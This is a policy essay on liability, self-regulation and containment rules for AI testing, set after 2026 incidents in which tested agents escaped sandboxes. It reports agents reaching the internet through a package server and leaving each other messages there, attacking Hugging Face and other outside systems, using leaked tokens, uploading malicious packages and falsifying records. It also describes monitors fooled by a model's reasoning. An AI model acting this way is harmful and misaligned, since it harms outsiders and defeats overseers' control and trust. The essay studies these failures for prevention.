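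The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the 2026 incidents have revived calls for such a law, including for harm done during testing.

Access to evidence would be important after a failed test because the victim sees the intrusion on its own servers, while the developer holds the record of what the model did and why. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of that record. Strict liability spares the victim from proving what the developer did wrong, but the victim must still connect the intrusion to a particular model.

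### Open models and other objections

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, say liability would make them pay for things they cannot control. Meta and others raised this objection in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have exposed developers to penalties for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the model, monitor its users or inspect their sandboxes. Moonshot, for example, had no say in how Frontier Security set up the sandbox from which Kimi K3 escaped.

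One reply is that the developer chose to publish the weights and should bear the foreseeable results. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. That rule seems too harsh on Moonshot, since Frontier Security did not need to alter Kimi K3 to put it in a badly configured sandbox.

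A law on failed containment can avoid most of this dispute by placing the main liability on whoever runs the test. Moonshot would pay for escapes from its own sandboxes, and Frontier Security would pay for escapes from the sandbox it set up. The objection applies much more strongly to liability for what criminals do with a model after its release.

Other critics fear that strict liability would slow innovation, including work whose benefits go mostly to the public. Weil answers that a government can subsidise those benefits directly, so it need not let developers impose risks on strangers as a hidden subsidy. I expect liability and innovation to conflict less over containment than over AI development in general, because a company can isolate a test without giving up the model.

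Courts also have limits. According to a statement to US senators published by the Institute for Law & AI, existing liability law will sometimes work well for AI but may also penalise the wrong parties and leave victims without compensation. Courts decide one dispute at a time, so developers could wait years for a clear rule. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* compares supporters of AI liability to the earlier reformers who changed American tort law. It grants that both groups mean well and have a point, including about users who lack the expertise to judge an AI system's risks. That point is stronger for victims of a containment failure, who never chose to use the system.

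Weil himself lists harms that liability cannot address. If one company's progress pushes a rival to take less care, no court will make the first company pay for the rival's accident. Lawsuits also do little about developers in countries that do not enforce foreign judgments. He accepts that other policies would have to fill these gaps.

### When the developer and the evaluator share the fault

Irregular built the sandboxes with the open connection, and Anthropic ran its models in them without confirming that the sandboxes were offline. Suppose a victim of such a test loses $10 million, a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the evaluator 40%, and the evaluator can pay only $2 million.

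If each company owes only its own share, the victim collects $6 million from the developer but only $2 million of the evaluator's $4 million share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full $10 million from either company. The developer would end up paying $8 million, because the evaluator could reimburse it for only $2 million.

Joint and several liability is the better rule for containment failures because the developer chooses the evaluator and can check its finances, insurance and sandboxes, while the victim has no say in the choice. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow this kind of liability among developers, distributors and deployers, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm. A law on testing should name evaluators too, since it is unclear whether running a test makes an evaluator a "deployer".

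Contracts can undo this arrangement. A developer could require its evaluator to reimburse it for any claim, even one caused mainly by the developer's own mistake. A small evaluator might accept because it depends on the developer for work and for access to models. After a large loss, the developer would recover little, but its demand for reimbursement could bankrupt the evaluator and discourage others from testing dangerous models.

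The Future of Life Institute's bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests a similar aim. The case for banning contracts that move the cost from the evaluator to the developer is weaker, because the developer can usually pay. Even under such a contract, the evaluator should pay some of the cost of its own mistakes, perhaps through an insurance excess, so that it still has a reason to check the connection before each run.

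Incidents at AISI and CAISI would need separate treatment. AISI chose to give its agents open internet access, and a law that made only developers liable could leave Anthropic paying for that decision. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence in many cases, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the statute allowing these suits does not allow strict liability claims. If CAISI's sandbox failed, a strict liability law might therefore make the developer liable but not the agency that ran the test. Congress could solve this by requiring the government to compensate victims of its tests and letting it recover a share from any developer that contributed to the failure.

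### Whether following a standard should be a defence

If a government also sets testing standards, it has to decide how much legal protection developers get for following them. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. Under strict liability, a developer can be liable however careful it was, so compliance would not help unless the statute provided otherwise.

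Developers would prefer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. For example, the RISE Act, a bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would give developers immunity for certain errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products. A safe harbour makes costs predictable and gives companies a strong reason to comply, but if the standard is bad, victims may have to bear the losses.

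A standard written in early 2026 might well have approved a sandbox like OpenAI's, whose only connection was to an internal package server. If meeting that standard were a complete defence, OpenAI could have complied, lost control of its agents through an unknown flaw and owed Hugging Face nothing. It would also have had little reason to look for a safer design. OpenAI itself has not asked for complete protection, and its June 2026 blueprint for federal law would keep liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this liability is what would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a single principle.

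A partial defence would fit containment better. A developer that had followed an approved standard would still have to compensate the people its model harmed, but would be exempt from fines and ordinary punitive damages. Weil's version of punitive damages would need different treatment, because it is meant to charge for risk even when nobody has behaved badly.

The defence should depend on the sandbox's actual state during the run. If the standard required an offline sandbox, the open connection at Irregular would have violated it, whatever the two companies believed or had written down.

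## The case for letting companies write their own rules, with or without outside audits

Standards and penalties both need the government to act, by writing rules for tests or setting the penalty for a failure. Some people instead want developers to write their own rules because they think AI testing changes too quickly for official ones, but they disagree about whether the law should require an outside check. The Trump administration has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is a management-based rule that would make developers follow their own plans and hire outside auditors.

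### Why a company's own rules might work better

The models a sandbox must contain can change a great deal within months, as their scores on AISI's hacking tasks showed. A government rule written for one generation could be out of date before it takes effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed how they run tests within months of the 2026 incidents, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give its regulator 180 days just to write the first rules.

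Test setups also differ. If a sandbox installs software through a package server, someone has to watch that server, and if it has no network, staff need a safe way to bring software in. A company can plan for the setup it has, but a national rule has to fit every setup or push everyone towards the same one.

The freedom to change a rule quickly helps only if the organisation uses it. AISI writes its own test procedures, but it kept giving agents open internet access after they became capable of abusing it.

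### The executive order and the White House accord

The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme, headed by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) contrasts this programme with the export controls that the government used against Anthropic the same month. He complains that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Developers can decline to take part in the programme, but they now know that the government might use such powers instead. Like other checks at release, the programme does little to make earlier tests safer.

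On 29 September, President Trump signed a broader agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

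Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee the arrangement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how that would work for tests, because a company may want to expose a rival's failures but has no access to the rival's sandboxes.

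The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and schedule for technical controls |
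| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The White House wants the controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face and Irregular. But the standards are internal, and the December commitments do not define "unexpected", so companies could disagree about whether it covers agents that use a package server as a message board. The commitments also do not specify who qualifies as an auditor or what the auditor may inspect.

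Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor who has never seen one of its sandboxes. A company that misses a date faces no penalty.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on assurances about oversight that the state considers misleading, and a company that announced controls it did not have would risk a similar claim. That risk encourages companies to be truthful about their controls, but also to promise little.

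### What developers did without being forced

The best evidence for trusting developers is how some of them behaved in the summer of 2026. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, searched its old test records, and published three incidents that California's law probably did not require it to report. It later replaced its first explanation with one less flattering to its models. OpenAI stopped its tests, let outside investigators in, and published a detailed account of the warnings it had missed.

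Outsiders prompted some of these disclosures. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and Google confirmed its own case only after a newspaper reported it. Anthropic's internal search missed the January break-in, which the company found while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR.

Critics of self-regulation reply that the good behaviour came late. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in May, about eight weeks before the company stopped the tests. Anthropic had records of its January break-in for about seven months without noticing it. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The coalition called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward,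 but objected that the companies decide how far those commitments go.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A company may have good reasons to rewrite its rules, and the case for self-regulation assumes that it sometimes will. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is justified or just convenient for the company unless someone independent can see the evidence behind it.

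### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In Trahan's release, their co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that a model's escape from a test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

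The July bill sorts developers into three tiers by their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model at or before deployment; report critical safety incidents |
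| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an independent audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the law might not cover a company that found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says reviews would take place at least every two years.

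A framework would have to cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The regulator would set minimum requirements, but the company would decide most of its framework's commitments on sandboxes, as it does under California's law.

The bill provides two kinds of outside check. The annual auditor determines whether a company followed its framework. If the company promised offline sandboxes in its framework and one has an open connection, the auditor should record a breach. But if the framework doesn't mention sandboxes, the auditor has little to check, and the IVO is responsible for objecting that the plan is inadequate.

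The bill uses IVOs to help safety testing keep pace with AI development. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the idea and promotes it. The government licenses and oversees private verifiers, which work out how to test each company's safety measures. They can change a test method without waiting for an agency to amend a regulation. Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

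An IVO would judge whether a company's measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult for the same reason that Weil's juries would struggle to put a probability on a disaster that did not happen. An IVO would also have little reason to look at a sandbox leak that might cost a stranger a few million dollars, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

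For incident reporting, California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, but the July bill's summary lists loss of control without that condition. If a court read the phrase to include agents that reach the internet without permission, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May. The report would have been due within 72 hours, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the agents because it could shut them down at any time. The bill also would not have required the Under Secretary to act on the report.

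A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, reports or IVOs could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. If it had promised offline sandboxes but left a connection open for 100 days, the maximum penalty for that violation would be $100 million. California's law allows $1 million per violation, with no daily multiplier.

The strongest power belongs to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover research models that a company never plans to release, such as the one in OpenAI's test. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

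### What changed between July and November

The main change concerns state laws. The June draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. The July bill would have blocked only new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but this would still have displaced much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. ARI objected to this and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. But Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

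Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and still sets no binding federal safety standards.

The bill may lose its Republican support because of the change. Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real federal duties in exchange for overriding state AI laws, which he had long wanted to do. The new version lacks that override, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

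### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among lawmakers when Politico published a confidential draft of it on 16 October. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and would override state laws on the same subjects. But it would give the government much less power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

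| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, who must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing | A federal court, if the department petitions it and proves the case |
| Danger required | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
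| Room for new standards | The department can set minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for IVOs | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

The danger must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Most of the 2026 incidents fit the last two categories, but none came close to the required scale. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or losses near $1 billion from any of them.

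The draft concerns the risk of harm, however, so the Commerce Department could point to what might have happened next. Its best examples would be the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded and the malicious code that an AISI agent tried to add to an open-source project. Damage can spread very widely through software supply chains. The 2017 NotPetya malware, which started from a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. But the Mythos package ran on only 15 systems before it was removed, and the damage would have had to average $67 million per system to reach $1 billion. A court would probably want evidence that much greater harm was about to happen.

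A petition would also have come too late. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for three days, and OpenAI linked them to the attack a week after it ended. The Secretary's faster power under the FRONTIER Act would have been too late as well, and it requires nearly the same level of danger as a petition.

Defenders of a high threshold can reasonably say that withdrawing a model is a drastic response to a leak that costs a victim a few million dollars. Smaller failures should lead to a repaired sandbox, compensation or a fine. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of the draft, says it has better ways of handling containment failures than the FRONTIER Act.

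Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

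Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because it lost two models to a sudden government order in June. The FRONTIER Act offers a compromise in which the Secretary acts first and must defend the decision soon afterwards. The ban on new standards is harder to justify, because if AI changes too fast for Congress to write good rules, a law that only Congress can update will also become outdated.

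Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested future policy proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

### Who pays the auditor, what it can see and whether it can stop a test

Audits could fail because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's law to compete over who can cause their clients the least trouble. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again the next year. The market would also be small. If the FRONTIER Act's top tier had five companies, an IVO that offended one of them could lose a fifth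 of its possible customers.

A licence helps because a lenient IVO risks losing its whole business. The regulator could go further by assigning an IVO to each company and collecting the fee itself. It should also stop an IVO from selling test environments to the companies it checks. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the sandboxes that had the open connection, and it would have been a poor judge of its own work.

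Even a company-paid audit may be better than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal reviews, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. This is less of a problem for a containment audit, which can directly test whether traffic escapes a sandbox.

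The auditor needs enough access to do that. OpenAI decided which dates METR and Redwood Research could examine. Under the July bill, an IVO could see a developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. That would be a large improvement, but records can be wrong. Anthropic's and Irregular's, for example, would have wrongly described a sandbox as offline. An IVO should therefore have an explicit right to run its own tests inside a sandbox, including one that a supplier operates. It also needs staff to speak freely, but the July bill gave whistleblowers no protected way to report violations.

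An IVO could not stop a test under the July bill. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and started compromising Hugging Face on 11 July, so an IVO that used its full 72 hours could have sent the referral on the day the attack began. It probably would have sent nothing, because agents looking for a way to fool a scoring program would not have seemed likely to kill 50 people.

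It is even less clear what happens when an IVO finds that a company's measures are merely inadequate. Bullock noticed that under the June draft, a developer could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but might not have to act on the auditor's findings. The July bill added emergency orders, but only for imminent catastrophes, so developers still might not have to act on findings about ordinary containment failures.

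Congress could make it a violation to ignore a serious containment finding, and let an IVO pause a test while the developer investigates. False alarms would sometimes interrupt expensive runs, but OpenAI already accepts that risk under its new rule on pausing after severe alerts. A law could give an IVO the power to enforce a similar rule.

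## Whether written rules would have prevented the 2026 failures

A mandatory standard does little good if a tester could have followed it and still lost control of a model. Supporters of mandates propose many measures, six of which bear most directly on the 2026 cases. These would require a tester to disconnect the sandbox from every network, check all network paths before each run, monitor runs live, stop a run after a serious alert, let an outsider inspect the environment, and describe that environment truthfully to the model.

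The table assumes each tester followed one rule and changed nothing else. "Likely" means the rule would probably have prevented most of the harmful acts.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic, at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Likely: agents got out through the package server, which a full ban would have removed | Likely: the models used an open connection | Likely: all 19 actions took place on the internet |
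| Check of network paths | No: the package server was a permitted path, and its flaw was unknown | Likely: the sandbox was meant to be offline, so any working connection was an error | No: AISI had opened the connection on purpose |
| Live monitoring | Possibly: a monitor could have raised the alarm before the attack, but staff let a run continue after an earlier alert | Possibly: one of Anthropic's new monitors catches this behaviour, but another missed the Mythos 5 case | Likely: most of the actions came from one agent over several days |
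| Duty to stop after an alert | Possibly: the June run would have ended, but later runs could still have used the second flaw | No: nobody received an alert | No: staff stopped the runs within an hour anyway |
| Outside inspection | Possibly: an inspector might have objected to the shared server | Likely, if the inspector tried the connection | Possibly: an inspector might have questioned open access, but it was common practice |
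| Truthful description | No: some agents knew that they were attacking an outside company | Possibly: the models were told that they were offline, but one attacked a company it knew was real | Possibly: a faulty prompt misled some agents, but others misbehaved without it |

Cutting off network access is the only rule that would probably have worked in all three cases, though it also removes tools and realism that testers want. Several of the other rules depend on each other. Monitoring and a duty to stop, for example, would have had a better chance together. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert but no duty to stop. Its responders let the run continue even though, according to OpenAI, they had traced the activity to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. At Irregular, a duty to stop would have had no effect because nobody raised an alarm, even though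 the Claude runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Live monitoring is also difficult. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software flags much of the models' legitimate work because they are supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic tried its new monitoring tools on the old transcripts. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitor caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so neither result shows how well the tools would handle a new kind of escape.

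The truthful-description rule would have helped least in OpenAI's case. One of its agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Instructions may work better than a truthful description. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. Because the software and instructions changed together, the experiments do not show how much the instructions alone would help. According to OpenAI, the prompt at AISI listed which systems were in and out of scope, but some agents still went outside the test network.

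Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies when a connection is open, whereas the second becomes false. But a prompt cannot replace containment. Anthropic says an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in the January incident after being unable to abort its task. If the model had no way to quit, a better prompt would not have helped.

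### How much three cases can prove

All three cases are failures. A researcher would also need records of tests where containment held, including the measures used, to estimate how much a rule reduces escapes. Many of those testers may have skipped the same checks and been lucky.

The testers also supplied most of the evidence about what would have helped. A company has reason to favour explanations that make its failure look fixable, and the outside review at OpenAI did not cover how the company responded to the warnings. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Before they published the report, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

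Anthropic's record has gaps too. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that the company had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of such an incident. If someone had, Anthropic could not easily argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

A single case can show that a rule is insufficient. OpenAI's agents escaped through a permitted service, so checking only for forbidden connections is not enough, however rare such escapes are. It is also fairly certain that testing the connection would have exposed the error at Irregular, because that depends on how networks work and not on how often models misbehave. The judgements about monitoring and prompts are weaker because they depend on what a model or a staff member would have done differently.

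### A sandbox that is isolated only on paper

On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package server. A rule against "direct internet access" would not have prevented this, because the sandbox complied with it throughout.

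A routine check of the server might not have helped either. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. About 35 hours later, an agent found a way through. To catch this flaw in advance, a tester would have needed to attack the server with something about as capable as the models under test.

Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration before an evaluation and then try to escape. The model should do this under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. This rule is much more demanding than "check every connection". It might have exposed OpenAI's second flaw, but a model that fails to escape in this test may still succeed in one of the thousands of runs that follow.

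Extending the ban to indirect access helps, and OpenAI has done so for its own high-risk work. Its new policy forbids "direct or transitive Internet access", where "transitive" means through another system. But the policy allows models used in that work to access a cached internet service for specific tasks. Anthropic's rules for partners also allow one outside connection, to the model itself, which often runs on the developer's computers.

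Most practical rules will need exceptions like these, and each exception leaves the model some software to attack. A better rule would require testers to list every service the sandbox can reach and show that outsiders would remain protected if the model took over any one of them. OpenAI's package server would have failed that test even if nobody had known about either flaw, because whoever controlled it could reach the internet.

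### Would a checklist have been enough?

The dispute over Irregular concerns a simpler failure, an open connection. Andrew Yoon of CivAI told TechCrunch that an outside auditor would "certainly" have found it, and that even a meeting to go through a checklist would have caught it. He called the failure a sign of "very severe corner cutting". An unnamed source told TechCrunch that Irregular reviewed its environments continuously, with outside help.

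Irregular's account gives each side some support. Before using a fictional company name, its engineers normally check that no real company or website has it. This checklist item failed in the test where models attacked a real organisation of the same name, because the website was obscure and the initial review missed it. But the mistake would have done no harm in an offline sandbox, and Irregular accepts that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

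A meeting might have been enough, depending on what people asked in it. Anthropic and Irregular blame a misunderstanding about the setup, so both might have answered yes to "Is the network configured as agreed?" Trying to load an outside web page from inside the sandbox would have shown in seconds whether it could reach the internet. Yoon is probably right that a good check would have found the connection, but "certainly" is too strong for an outside audit. If the source is right, reviews involving outside parties had already missed it, and nobody has published what those reviews covered.

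The charge of corner cutting is harder to assess. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations across several models. Such short deadlines make skipped checks more likely, but they also suggest that some of the pressure came from developers' release schedules. A rule requiring a check before each run would help by giving the evaluator a reason to refuse a deadline that left no time for one. The check would have to be repeated because settings change and people keep registering new web addresses that may match a fictional target.

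Security executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* also called the failures preventable. One of them, Robert Costello of the technology firm Merlin Group, said he would expect frontier companies to lead in "designing systems that assume human error". That is a fair criticism of a setup in which one wrong setting exposed outsiders. But the executives spoke weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so their comments are better evidence about the open connection at Irregular than about the flaws in OpenAI's package server.

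### What a regulator could have known in 2025

A rule written in 2025 could have required testers to check connections, block outgoing traffic by default and stop a run after a serious alert. These were ordinary security practices, and NIST's catalogue already included the default block. AI testing had also given warning that a model might respond to a broken task by using an opening its testers had overlooked. In September 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model described a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that a misconfiguration had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the flag, the text it had been asked to find. It did not attack any outsider.

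In April 2026, before Anthropic discovered its own incidents, its security team began a company-wide effort that included blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters. Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A mandatory rule could have made a real difference by requiring Anthropic to cover evaluations with a precaution it already understood.

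AISI's case is more mixed. AISI says that open internet access had been common practice in frontier evaluations, and that it had not previously seemed necessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid manipulating people. A regulator in 2025 would probably have accepted both positions. But AISI says it used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. A rule requiring a written reason for every exception to those controls would have been reasonable at the time, and might have made AISI reconsider this exception as models improved.

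Other measures would have been harder to think of in advance. Package servers are a normal way to supply software, and few regulators in 2025 would have banned them or told testers to watch for separate agents leaving each other messages in a software store. But by June 2026, OpenAI's responders had seen agents do this. The difficulty of foreseeing the problem therefore excuses the original design of the sandbox much more than the decision to keep the test running.

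### A rule against any unauthorised outside effect

A performance rule could avoid the need to predict each route out of a test. Suppose the law had required that a test have "no unauthorised effect outside the test" and left the method to the tester. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents would all have broken that rule, whether the cause was an unknown flaw, an open connection or a bad prompt.

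OpenAI would also have breached the performance rule more than six weeks before the main attack. On 26 May, its agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed on the internet, and used them to create a repository and set up a program on Hugging Face that relayed web traffic. The agents had reached the internet through a service that OpenAI provided for controlled web access, so checking connections against an approved list might not have revealed a problem. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this episode was connected to the main attack.

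AISI's case shows that the rule would need careful wording. The institute had authorised its agents to use the internet, so "unauthorised" would have to mean without the permission of the outside system's owner. "Effect" is also hard to define. GPT-5.6 Sol put a server containing attack code on the public internet, and AISI counted this among the 19 unsanctioned actions. But OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server, so a court might find that it had affected nobody. The rule could cover attempts as well as effects, but that would lead to more arguments about what counts as an attempt.

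A performance rule also does not cover weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. A rule requiring checks could have made the company fix them sooner.

A tester can break a performance rule without knowing it. Anthropic believed that the sandboxes at Irregular were offline, so in January it would have thought it was complying while its model broke into other people's systems. The rule would have prevented that intrusion only if the threat of a penalty had led Anthropic to test the connection beforehand.

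## Whether penalties would make developers invest in containment

A penalty prevents an escape only if the developer decides before the test that better containment is cheaper than risking the penalty. Economists have studied this decision for dangerous activities since the 1970s. In their simplest models, a company takes the right amount of care if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, but a frontier developer can often expect to pay for only part of it.

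### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical private accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

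He put the argument in mathematical form in a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x). Society wants to keep the total of care and expected harm as low as possible:

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises a different total:

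x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that someone sues after an accident, y is the most the company can pay, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and that amount. If lawsuits are uncertain, or the harm exceeds what the company can pay, it spends too little on care.

The regulator in this model cannot tell one company's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard to fit the average. Safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. Liability avoids this because each company judges its own risk. That is an advantage in AI testing, where the developer knows its AI models and tasks best.

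But a regulator can also know things that companies don't. Shavell extended the model to cover a risk that all the companies share and only the regulator can measure. A company that underestimates a risk will spend too little on preventing it, even if it expects to pay for every accident. The open connection at Irregular was a shared risk of this kind. Four developers had incidents there, and each could see only its own tests, but a regulator that received reports from all four could have noticed the common supplier.

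**Ability to pay.** *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that a company that cannot pay the full amount it legally owes will take too little care and run the risky activity too often. A large developer could easily pay for an intrusion that costs its victim a few million dollars, so for it the problem arises mainly with catastrophes. A small outside evaluator might be unable to pay for even an ordinary intrusion.

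**The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know whom to sue, or a lawsuit may cost more than they lost. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, imagines a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, and the injurer has no reason to take the precaution. Some owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package may be in this position, even though trying the connection before the test would have cost almost nothing.

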